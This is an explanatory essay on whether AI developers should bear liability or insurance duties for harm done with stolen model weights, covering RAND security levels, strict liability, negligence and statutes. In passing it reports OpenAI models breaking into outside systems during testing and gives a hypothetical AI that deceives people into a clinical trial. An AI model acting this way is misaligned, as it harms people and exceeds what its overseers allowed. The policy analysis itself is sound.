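# Liability and insurance for the harms of stolen AI model weights

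## How stolen model weights can harm outsiders, and the remedies proposed

Model weights are the numbers that make up an AI model, which its developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines. If a foreign state steals a copy and uses it to mount attacks, most of the damage is likely to fall on people who never dealt with the developer. Lawyers and economists have proposed two kinds of remedy, liability and insurance, that would make the developer bear the cost of this damage without telling it how to guard its computers. Liability rules would make the developer pay for the harm, while an insurer, which would have to pay the claims, would set the developer's premiums in advance according to its security.

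### What a thief gets

Much of the discussion of weight theft starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND focused on the weights because the data, computing power and training techniques that make a model expensive to develop all go into them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek news report of December 2026, puts the cost of the strongest models in the billions. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words, and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

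A thief can also take the weights all at once. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they are a single digital object, whereas a developer's know-how is spread across source code, documents and the minds of its staff. The weights run to terabytes, which gives defenders some chance of noticing the transfer, but they have very little chance of undoing it afterwards. The developer still has its own copy, so the thief has nothing to give back, and the thief can duplicate the file on any number of machines beyond the reach of the developer and its country's courts. By 2024 RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

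A developer that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse some requests, monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had closed accounts that year to shut down campaigns by at least seven Chinese laboratories. The laboratories were training their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation that does not involve taking the weights. A thief who has the weights can run the model without being monitored or cut off, and can train it further until it stops refusing requests or gets better at whatever the thief wants it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, compares the danger to that of models whose developers publish the weights,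 but potentially without any of the mitigations. It adds that thieves would be free of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push a company towards caution.

### How well developers guard their weights

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the scale people in the field now use to describe a developer's security. Each of its five levels is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

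| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic control of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
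| SL4 | Most standard operations of the leading state hacking groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights in storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its interviewees agreed far more about the lower security levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centres, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national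 effort to reach it. Nevo also warned that AI models will increasingly help attackers of modest means, so defences that keep criminals out now may not do so later.

Developers do not publish a grade on this scale, so readers have to infer their position from other sources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' own safety rules, quotes the scope of Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets, but not a state that devises a novel attack specifically against the developer. Anthropic expected to need a standard that covered such an attack. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in an August 2026 risk report that its security would not suffice against sophisticated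 insiders or advanced state hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the level needed.

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI stood at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Newsit reported that Anthropic accepted that it must invest more against advanced state threats, and that OpenAI said it had many layers of protection. These replies do not settle the matter, so SL3 or slightly below seems the best estimate for the two companies. There is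 less evidence about other companies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some had made no public commitments on security.

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights, according to the same survey, and no confirmed case appears to have surfaced by December 2026. The press reports of that month concern exposure to theft, not an actual theft. Thefts may still have gone undetected or undisclosed. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of never became public, and most long-running intrusions of this sort last for years before the victim finds them. Without a known theft, there is also no lawsuit over one, so the argument about liability relies on analogies.

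### Who bears the loss

The developer bears some of the loss from a theft. A rival gets for free a model that the developer spent a fortune to build, the developer's lead shrinks, some customers may leave, and its reputation suffers. But the developer can keep selling access to the model as before. If the thief is an intelligence service that uses its copy in secret, the developer may not lose any customers.

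*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the gravest case for outsiders, in which a stolen model speeds up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A less remote case emerged in December 2026, when, as Gupta reports, American officials disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software able to break some of the encryption that protects financial systems, communications and national security information. The officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. But if a hostile state copied a model with that ability, the banks and governments that rely on the encryption would suffer, along with everyone who relies on them. For scale, RAND cites an estimate that NotPetya, a single piece of destructive malware that spread in 2017, cost more than $10 billion worldwide.

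Economists call the part of a loss that falls on people other than the decision-maker an external cost. A company acting in its own interest will buy security up to the point where the next dollar spent saves it a dollar, without counting the external cost. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *AI Security Priorities*, which calls for public investment in "security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially". Several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security services to AI developers and, as they disclose, could profit from their recommendations. Simple arithmetic, however, leads to the same conclusion.

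### An invented developer

Suppose that a theft would cost a developer $2 billion and would cost outsiders $50 billion. In any given year the chance of a theft is 5%. For an extra $300 million a year, the developer could bring that chance down to 4%. All of these figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected loss per year:

| Millions of dollars a year | Without the extra security | With it | Saving |
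|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's expected loss | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Outsiders' expected loss | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Everyone's expected loss | 2,600 | 2,080 | 520 |

The developer would spend $300 million to save itself $20 million, so it declines. The same purchase would save society as a whole $520 million, a net gain of $220 million. This can happen even when managers calculate correctly on behalf of their shareholders.

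A Pigouvian charge, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, closes the gap by making the developer pay the external cost. Each year, the state would charge the developer for the loss that its model can be expected to inflict on outsiders. The charge would be $2.5 billion with the present security and $2 billion with better security. Spending $300 million on better security would then save the developer $520 million, including $500 million in lower charges, so the developer would buy it out of the same self-interest that led it to refuse before.

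The purchase falls $280 million short of being worthwhile for the developer, so charging the developer for only 56% of the outsiders' loss would be enough to change its decision. A charge on a tenth of that loss would have no effect on the decision.

The charge leaves the developer free to decide what security to buy. If the extra security cost $600 million, the developer would rightly pay the higher charge instead, since the security would cost more than it saved. If an engineer found a way to get the same protection for $100 million, the developer would choose that. Even after the improvement, the developer would still owe $2 billion a year, which gives it a reason to consider whether the model earns enough to justify the danger of keeping it.

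### Liability, insurance and mandates

Tort law, the body of rules under which one private party must compensate another for a wrong, can have a similar effect without a special tax, and it already applies to AI companies. Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that until legislatures act, it will be the main law governing the most advanced AI. Courts award damages after the harm, so nobody has to estimate the probability of a theft in advance to set the amount. A developer that faces a 5% chance each year of owing $50 billion has an expected cost of $2.5 billion a year, the same as under the tax, provided that the victims can sue and win and that the developer has the $50 billion.

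Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The victim has to show that failure, and a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, however serious the theft. Industry practice is relevant to the standard of care but does not determine it. Kierans and colleagues explain that American courts have held defendants to "reasonable practice" even where common practice was laxer.

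Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. If the hypothetical developer bought its extra security and a state stole the weights anyway, the developer would still owe the outsiders their $50 billion. Victims do not have to prove that the defendant was careless, but they must still prove that its conduct caused their loss in the sense the law requires.

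In return for a premium, liability insurance pays the damages that the insured owes to other people. Cover for the developer's own losses is a separate product. An insurer that could measure the risk would charge the hypothetical developer about $2.5 billion a year, or about $2 billion after the improvement, plus the insurer's own costs and profit. The discount would give the developer the same incentive to make the improvement as the Pigouvian charge.

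When insurance is compulsory, the law bars anyone without cover from an activity, as most countries do with driving. Victims can then receive some money even if the person at fault has none. Compulsory insurance also stops a developer from ignoring the risk by going uninsured and relying on bankruptcy to limit what it would have to pay.

Under a security mandate, a legislature or agency requires developers to take particular security measures, or to reach a level such as SL4, and penalises those that fall short even if nobody steals anything. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, called for something of this kind in Gupta's report, saying that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Liability instead lets the developer choose its measures and makes it pay for harm that results from a theft. Compulsory insurance is closer to a mandate because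 the law requires the developer to buy cover, and an insurer may insist on particular precautions before selling it. But the law leaves the developer and insurer to agree on those precautions.

There are four main positions on what to do. Supporters of strict liability would make a developer pay for harm done with its stolen weights however well it had guarded them, so that it has to consider the full cost to outsiders when deciding what to build and how to protect it. Supporters of negligence, including Ramakrishnan, would make the developer pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. They argue that advanced AI also brings the public benefits for which the developer is never paid. Supporters of compulsory insurance would require developers to insure any sufficiently dangerous model they run, which would help fund victims' compensation and give insurers their own reasons to inspect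 the developer's security. Sceptics of all three think lawsuits and premiums are poor tools against a foreign intelligence service, which no known defence reliably stops. They would have governments set security requirements or help provide the security.

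## The case for strict liability

American law already makes some people pay for harm that they took every reasonable care to prevent. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must compensate a passer-by hit by the rubble, and the owner of a pet tiger must compensate a neighbour it mauls. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, uses both examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* and would extend this strict liability to developers of the most advanced AI. His fullest account is *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the Oregon Law Review is due to publish in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two gaps in current law: victims must prove negligence, and courts greatly restrict punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Weil is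 highly confident of that description but calls his remedies "much more controversial".

### Why supporters think care is not enough

Strict liability makes the most difference when care cannot remove the danger, as with theft by a leading state. Outsiders would still face an expected loss of $2 billion a year after the hypothetical developer described earlier bought its extra security. A court might well find that the developer had taken reasonable care, in which case the developer would owe nothing under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the whole sum, as it would under a Pigouvian charge. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability is valuable because it directly addresses the core problem with advanced AI.

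Supporters also argue that carelessness is hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, writes in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), "Victims can't prove what they can't see." After a theft, the developer would hold most of the evidence about its defences, and even the developer might not know how the thief got in. Strict liability would spare victims from having to reconstruct the intrusion.

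In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Renee Henson (2024) argues for strict liability because AI's creators admit they do not know what good or harm their technology can do. She would pair strict liability with umbrella insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American statute on nuclear accidents. Her argument is stronger for unexpected behaviour by a model than for theft, since developers know that foreign states want their weights.

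Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) after OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems during testing in July 2026. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for one of the breaches. Porcaro argues that safeguards will always be imperfect and suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable for the harm. That would do little about theft. If a state ran a stolen copy on its own machines, it would be both host and user, and the developer would not be liable.

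### What the proposals say about theft

The proposal most directly relevant to stolen weights came from the Legal Priorities Project, a research group on law and AI. Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, asked Congress to "consider" either making developers strictly liable when someone did harm with "exfiltrated systems and open-sourced weights" (exfiltrated means copied out without permission) or creating a duty to keep weights secure. In its own summary, *AI Insight Forum* (2023), the group mentions only "strong incentives to secure and protect model weights". The statement is therefore not a firm call for strict liability for theft.

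Arnold acknowledged that even the most scrupulous security will sometimes fail, and suggested softening strict liability with a safe harbour, a legal protection developers could apply for, or limiting it to the largest developers. At a minimum, Arnold wrote, Congress should require leading developers to maintain adequate security and let an agency update the requirements. Arnold separately made a much firmer recommendation that developers be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. This recommendation had no exception for stolen models, so it would seem to cover the gravest harms a thief might cause.

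The most detailed legislative text is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states. It would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill classifies the "development, training, and release" of such a model as abnormally dangerous, but it does not mention theft or the mere holding of weights. After a theft, a victim could argue that the bill applies because the developer trained the model. The developer could reply that it never released the model, and that the bill excludes contributors whose part was too remote.

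The bill also has a special rule for developers that publish their weights, which would make them liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of release. If theft came under the bill's general clause, neither limit would apply, and a developer whose weights were stolen could be liable for longer than one that published them.

### Holding weights as an abnormally dangerous activity

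Courts take the law on dynamite largely from the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out the principles of American common law. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors for a court to weigh:

- how high the risk of harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
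- how far the activity is from being common
- whether it suits the place where it goes on
- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community

Strict liability under Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010) requires that an activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. Several of the factors apply differently to a developer that keeps weights on its servers than to one that publishes them.

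Anyone can download a published model, so some misuse is almost certain. Harm from weights that a developer keeps private requires a theft and then a harmful use, and nobody knows how likely that is. The potential harm is equally large in both cases and, for a model that could help make a biological weapon, its size clearly favours strict liability. Where the weights are stored matters little, because a thief can use the copy anywhere, although a court might treat storage on an internet-connected network as the digital equivalent of blasting in a city.

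The factor that most favors supporters is whether care can eliminate the risk. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet protect weights against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. But the *Restatement (Third)* considers the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care, and if everyone did, nobody would steal the weights. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), in which Oregon's highest court required the danger to lie in the activity itself and not in improper use of a product, and *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which North Carolina's highest court held that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make the owner automatically liable for another person's crime with it. Supporters can answer that the law has long treated storing explosives as abnormally dangerous, but explosives can detonate without anyone misusing them, whereas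 stored weights harm nobody until someone runs them.

Very few companies hold the weights of the most capable models, which suggests that the activity is uncommon. But the *Restatement (Third)* counts electricity supply as common even if only one company provides it, because the wires run everywhere. A court could treat AI services the same way. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous abilities will spread as more developers catch up. He quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that within a year and a half Chinese developers would publish models as capable at hacking as Anthropic's newest.

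The value of the activity also counts against strict liability under the older test, because a developer must hold the weights to provide any service with them. A court that followed existing doctrine would probably refuse to call holding weights abnormally dangerous, mainly because the harm depends on a thief. Weil himself accepts that applying the doctrine to software development would extend it significantly, though he thinks the extension fits its rationale. A legislature could declare the activity abnormally dangerous. Courts have some freedom too. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, objects that once judges treat strict liability as a policy tool, they are free to classify activities they favour as ordinary.

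Even a favourable ruling would leave some victims out. As Porcaro concedes, strict liability has traditionally dealt with injuries and property damage, not with financial loss or stolen data. People poisoned with a stolen model's help would therefore have a stronger claim than banks whose encryption the model broke.

### Punitive damages for near misses

According to Weil, most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. A company cannot pay more than it has, and there might be no functioning court in which to sue it. The prospect of damages for a catastrophe therefore has little effect on a developer beforehand. Weil would have courts award punitive damages earlier, for smaller harms that reveal the same danger. One of his examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives people into taking part and makes them ill. In *How Technical AI Safety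 Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he writes that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

Suppose that a thief uses a stolen model to shut down a regional power company, and that the same copy could have brought down the power supply of a whole continent. The figures are invented:

| Event | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
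| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| Near miss | 1 in 100 | $100 million | $1 million |

Under ordinary damages, the developer would expect to pay $1 million for the near miss and almost nothing for the catastrophe. The near miss happens in one case out of a hundred, so to add the missing $100 million to the developer's expected payment, a court must charge $10 billion when it does happen, in addition to the power company's $100 million in compensation.

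Most American states allow punitive damages only against a defendant that acted maliciously or with reckless disregard for others. A careful developer would have to compensate victims under strict liability, but would not owe punitive damages. A victim who cited Anthropic's admission in August 2026 that its security would not suffice against advanced state hackers would probably not prove recklessness, which usually means ignoring a known risk that one could have reduced at little cost. Stopping a leading state is expensive, if it is possible at all.

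The Constitution is a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award that accompanied $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The punitive award in the example is 100 times the compensation. At nine times, it would fall to $900 million and the developer would expect to pay $9 million, or 9% of the catastrophe's expected cost. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who make up nearly all the victims of the hypothetical catastrophe.

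Weil offers his scheme as a reform and does not claim that current law would permit it. State legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. They could not overrule the Supreme Court's limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, but supporters could argue that the limit rests partly on a defendant's right to fair notice of the penalty, which a statute with a published formula would provide. That argument might persuade the Court on the ratio, but it does not answer the objection about people outside the lawsuit. A legislature could avoid the problem by taxing the risk directly. One of liability's main advantages over a tax is that it normally requires no estimate of the catastrophe's probability, but Weil's formula does require one.

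Critics have also warned Weil that developers might prevent the small, embarrassing incidents and leave the large danger untouched. Weil agrees that this could happen, so he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one. Theft meets this condition unusually well, because keeping the weights from a thief prevents both the attack on the power company and the catastrophe. Weil also accepts that his scheme deters only catastrophes that smaller incidents tend to precede. Theft fits this pattern poorly, because an intelligence service that wants to keep its copy secret may cause no visible harm until it uses the model for something very large.

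### Ordinary tools and stolen weights

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability for misuse would penalise useful tools. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet, and another that sends e-mail so efficiently that a criminal can spread more malware. If the developers had to pay for these crimes, they would make their models less helpful to everyone. Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities would help, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid unaided may qualify, but the ability to find flaws in sophisticated software is a less clear case.

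Confining strict liability to stolen weights answers much of this. The developer would owe nothing for what its customers did, so it would have no reason to make its model refuse a programming lesson. It could reduce its exposure by improving security or by not keeping the most dangerous models. A threshold like the one in the Future of Life Institute's bill would spare it from paying for every fraudulent e-mail a thief sent.

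Strict liability would still discourage some useful activity. Ramakrishnan describes a university that receives a copy of a model's weights and adapts it to diagnose rare diseases. Each copy gives thieves another target, so a developer that had to pay for any theft would share fewer copies.

Arnold raised a larger difficulty with the senators. A developer could escape liability for theft by publishing its weights, since "what has been published openly can't be stolen", and the thief, like everyone else, would then get the same model for free. To prevent this, the law would have to make developers pay for misuse of published weights as well. Ramakrishnan's objection would then apply again, because people also use published models to learn programming and send e-mail. A high threshold of harm would again exclude the petty crimes, but a developer that published a generally useful model would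 still be liable for any catastrophe to which it contributed.

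## The case for negligence liability

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, gives a "qualified defense" of negligence liability in a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. He would hold a developer liable for what a thief does with its model only if the developer's carelessness helped the thief. One of his main arguments is that negligence covers careless storage and transport of weights, which more specialised kinds of liability tend to miss.

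### Two thefts that product liability misses

Ramakrishnan gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a developer guards a stored model poorly against its own staff, and an insider steals it and uses its dangerous abilities to kill many people. In the other, a developer takes too little care while physically transferring a model to a government body for classified safety testing, and a foreign adversary intercepts the weights and uses them to kill many people. Such transfers already happen. Ramakrishnan cites a press report that OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, took the weights of its o3 model in locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

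Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective goods, often without proof of carelessness. It applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product, according to the American Law Institute's restatement. The developer did not sell or distribute the copies in these two cases, so product liability doesn't cover either theft. That would be true even if every American court agreed that AI models are products, as a federal court in Florida held about a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Judges could expand the definition of distribution to include storage, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects, so if the law didn't require a commercial sale, a hobbyist who built an application on a free model might have to pay for the model's faults.

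The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Under Article 13, another party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The preamble gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability in a product.

This rule would help victims of a theft only if the product itself is defective. A smart lock that any hacker can open is defective, but the model that customers use may have no defect even if a state copies its weights by exploiting a flaw in the developer's network. Article 11 also excuses a manufacturer that proves it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which would protect a developer whose model was stolen before release. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice read the similar defence in the older directive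 as meant mainly for products that someone other than the producer had removed from the manufacturing process. If the model was already on sale, a victim could argue that the developer had placed it on the market, even though the thief's copy came from the developer's own servers. European victims who could not rely on the new directive would have to prove fault under national law, much as Americans would have to prove negligence.

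### Benefits that the developer is not paid for

Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence because strict liability makes a developer bear all the costs of its activity, although it collects only part of the benefits. After the hypothetical developer buys its extra security, outsiders still face an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If the developer earns $1.5 billion a year from the model and the public gains another $3 billion that the developer doesn't collect, society is $2.5 billion a year better off with the model. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $500 million a year and withdraw the model. Under negligence, a careful developer would owe nothing and keep the model running.

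The argument depends on the size of the benefit that the developer is not paid for. If it were only $200 million, the model would leave society $300 million a year worse off, and a negligence rule would still let the developer keep the model. Supporters of strict liability can cite *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case about a steam engine whose sparks set fire to a haystack. The judge said that if a machine could not earn enough to pay for the damage it did, the public was better off without it. Ramakrishnan replies that markets do not separate good activities from bad so reliably, and that liability has probably driven some valuable vaccines off the market.

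### Duty and breach

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that the victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

Duty is usually the easiest element of negligence to establish, because courts now recognise a general obligation not to expose others to unreasonable risks. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write that developers may already be liable for negligence in "developing, storing, or releasing" their systems. The main difficulty is that courts often find no duty to prevent a third party's crime. Choi notes an exception for defendants who increased the danger, and Ramakrishnan adds that courts often uphold the duty when a criminal stole something very dangerous from the defendant and severe harm was highly foreseeable.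 Developers that publish warnings about weight theft would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. Even if they owed a duty, they could still argue that a foreign state's crime ends their responsibility.

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. If the precaution would reduce the probability without eliminating it, P is the size of the reduction.

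For the invented developer, whose extra security would cut the yearly chance of a theft by one percentage point, the calculation is:

- B = $300 million
- P × L = 1% × $50 billion = $500 million

The developer is negligent if it declines to buy the security, even though the purchase would cost the developer more than the developer itself would save. If the same security cost $600 million, the developer could reasonably go without it and would owe nothing after a theft.

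The formula is hard to apply because nobody can measure P. With these figures, the $300 million is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a theft by more than 0.6 percentage points, and no expert could reliably tell a reduction of 0.4 points from one of 0.8. Jurors also seldom do the arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

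### Would the missing precaution have stopped the thief?

Besides proving carelessness and a theft, the victim must show that the careless aspect of the developer's conduct caused the harm, a requirement scholars call tortious-aspect causation. For example, the measures RAND lists under SL4 include a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a developer's servers. If a developer had no such limit and a thief sent the weights out over the network in an afternoon, the limit would probably have stopped or exposed the theft. If a bribed engineer instead walked out with a storage drive, the limit would have made no difference, and the developer would not be liable for omitting it.

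Ramakrishnan reports that Weil considers this requirement a reason to prefer strict liability. Weil is concerned with developers that skimp on safety testing, but the invented developer shows that the problem is at least as serious for theft. The extra security would prevent only one in five of the thefts expected without it. A victim who knew nothing about how the thief got in could therefore show only a 20% chance that the security would have prevented the theft. The usual standard of proof is more than 50%, so the victim would lose even though the developer had been negligent.

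Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the ordinary rules would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving victims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. Her lawyers had to show that the excess dose, not just the drug, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court or jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The defendant may then offer evidence that it did not.

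*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) resembles a weight theft more closely. A father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw what happened. California's highest court required the hotel to prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A developer that failed to keep access logs would likewise have deprived victims of the evidence they needed.

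The choice of rule has a large effect on the invented developer. The table shows what it would expect to pay each year if it skipped the extra security, assuming that courts always found it negligent, every victim sued, and it could pay:

| How courts treat causation | Expected liability, millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Evidence always reveals whether the security would have stopped the thief | 500 |
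| No such evidence, and victims must show a chance above 50% | 0 |
| No such evidence, and juries infer causation from the negligence | 2,500 |
| No such evidence, and courts award 20% of the loss | 500 |

Only the second rule makes skipping the $300 million of security cheaper than buying it. Under the third, a developer that skips it also pays for the 80% of thefts that the security would not have prevented. The developer can avoid this liability by buying the security, but if it is unsure how much security a court will consider reasonable, it may buy more than is worthwhile. The fourth rule gives the right incentive without requiring any evidence about the break-in. Some American courts use a version of it when a patient had a less than even chance of recovery and lost it through a doctor's mistake, but they have seldom extended it beyond medicine.

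*Zuchowicz* would help a victim most when the thief used the route that the missing precaution should have closed. It would help less if the thief was a leading state with many ways in, because the developer could call experts to testify that the state's spies would have found another. The victim could probably find experts who disagreed, since the experts RAND interviewed were divided on what could stop such a state. *Zuchowicz* was also a federal court's reading of Connecticut law, so courts outside Connecticut need not follow it.

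Finally, the victim must have suffered the right kind of harm and, as under strict liability, purely financial loss often does not qualify.

### What counts as reasonable security

Reasonable care is an objective standard, so a developer cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not know a common technique. Choi adds that the law would not expect a developer to adopt cutting-edge research not yet established in practice. SL5 is therefore an unlikely legal minimum, since RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could reach it. RAND's lower levels have no legal force either, but a victim's lawyers could use the lists of measures for those levels to identify what a developer had left out. A claim would be strongest if the developer had left out a cheap measure that several rivals had already adopted.

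Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts treat a failure to meet the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If the leading developers are at about SL3, a developer well below that would look careless. Following industry custom is weaker evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, although few other tugs carried them.

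Choi suggests that courts might instead hold AI developers to the customary standard used for doctors, who are generally not liable if they follow an accepted school of practice. He argues that AI methods change too quickly for a single standard of reasonableness. For weight security, a customary standard would let developers set their own standard. If all of them stopped at SL3, none would be liable for doing so, even if moving to SL4 was clearly justified under Hand's test. Choi's argument is also weaker for basic security than for AI development in general, because RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels.

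Victims could also cite a developer's failure to keep its published commitments as evidence of carelessness, but those commitments have limits. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not cover a state that devises a novel attack specifically against the company, so a theft of that kind would not show that Anthropic had broken its commitments.

The American Law Institute may provide more guidance. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes a project on the subject and lists Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University as its reporters, the scholars who draft the text.

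### Security duties in statutes

Three American states and the European Union have laws on protecting model weights. None of these laws creates a right to damages for the victims of a theft.

| Law | Duty to protect weights | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow one's own practices for securing unreleased weights | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
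| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with the practices described "in detail" | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware that holds them | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

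California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies this duty to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It sets no minimum level of security. "Unreleased" weights presumably include those of a model that customers can use but cannot download. The statute counts the "storage" of a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk. But a developer has to report a theft of weights in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer may not have to report a theft by a foreign service that has not yet used its copy. The amending bill in the New York State Senate (2026) defines incidents the same way but shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

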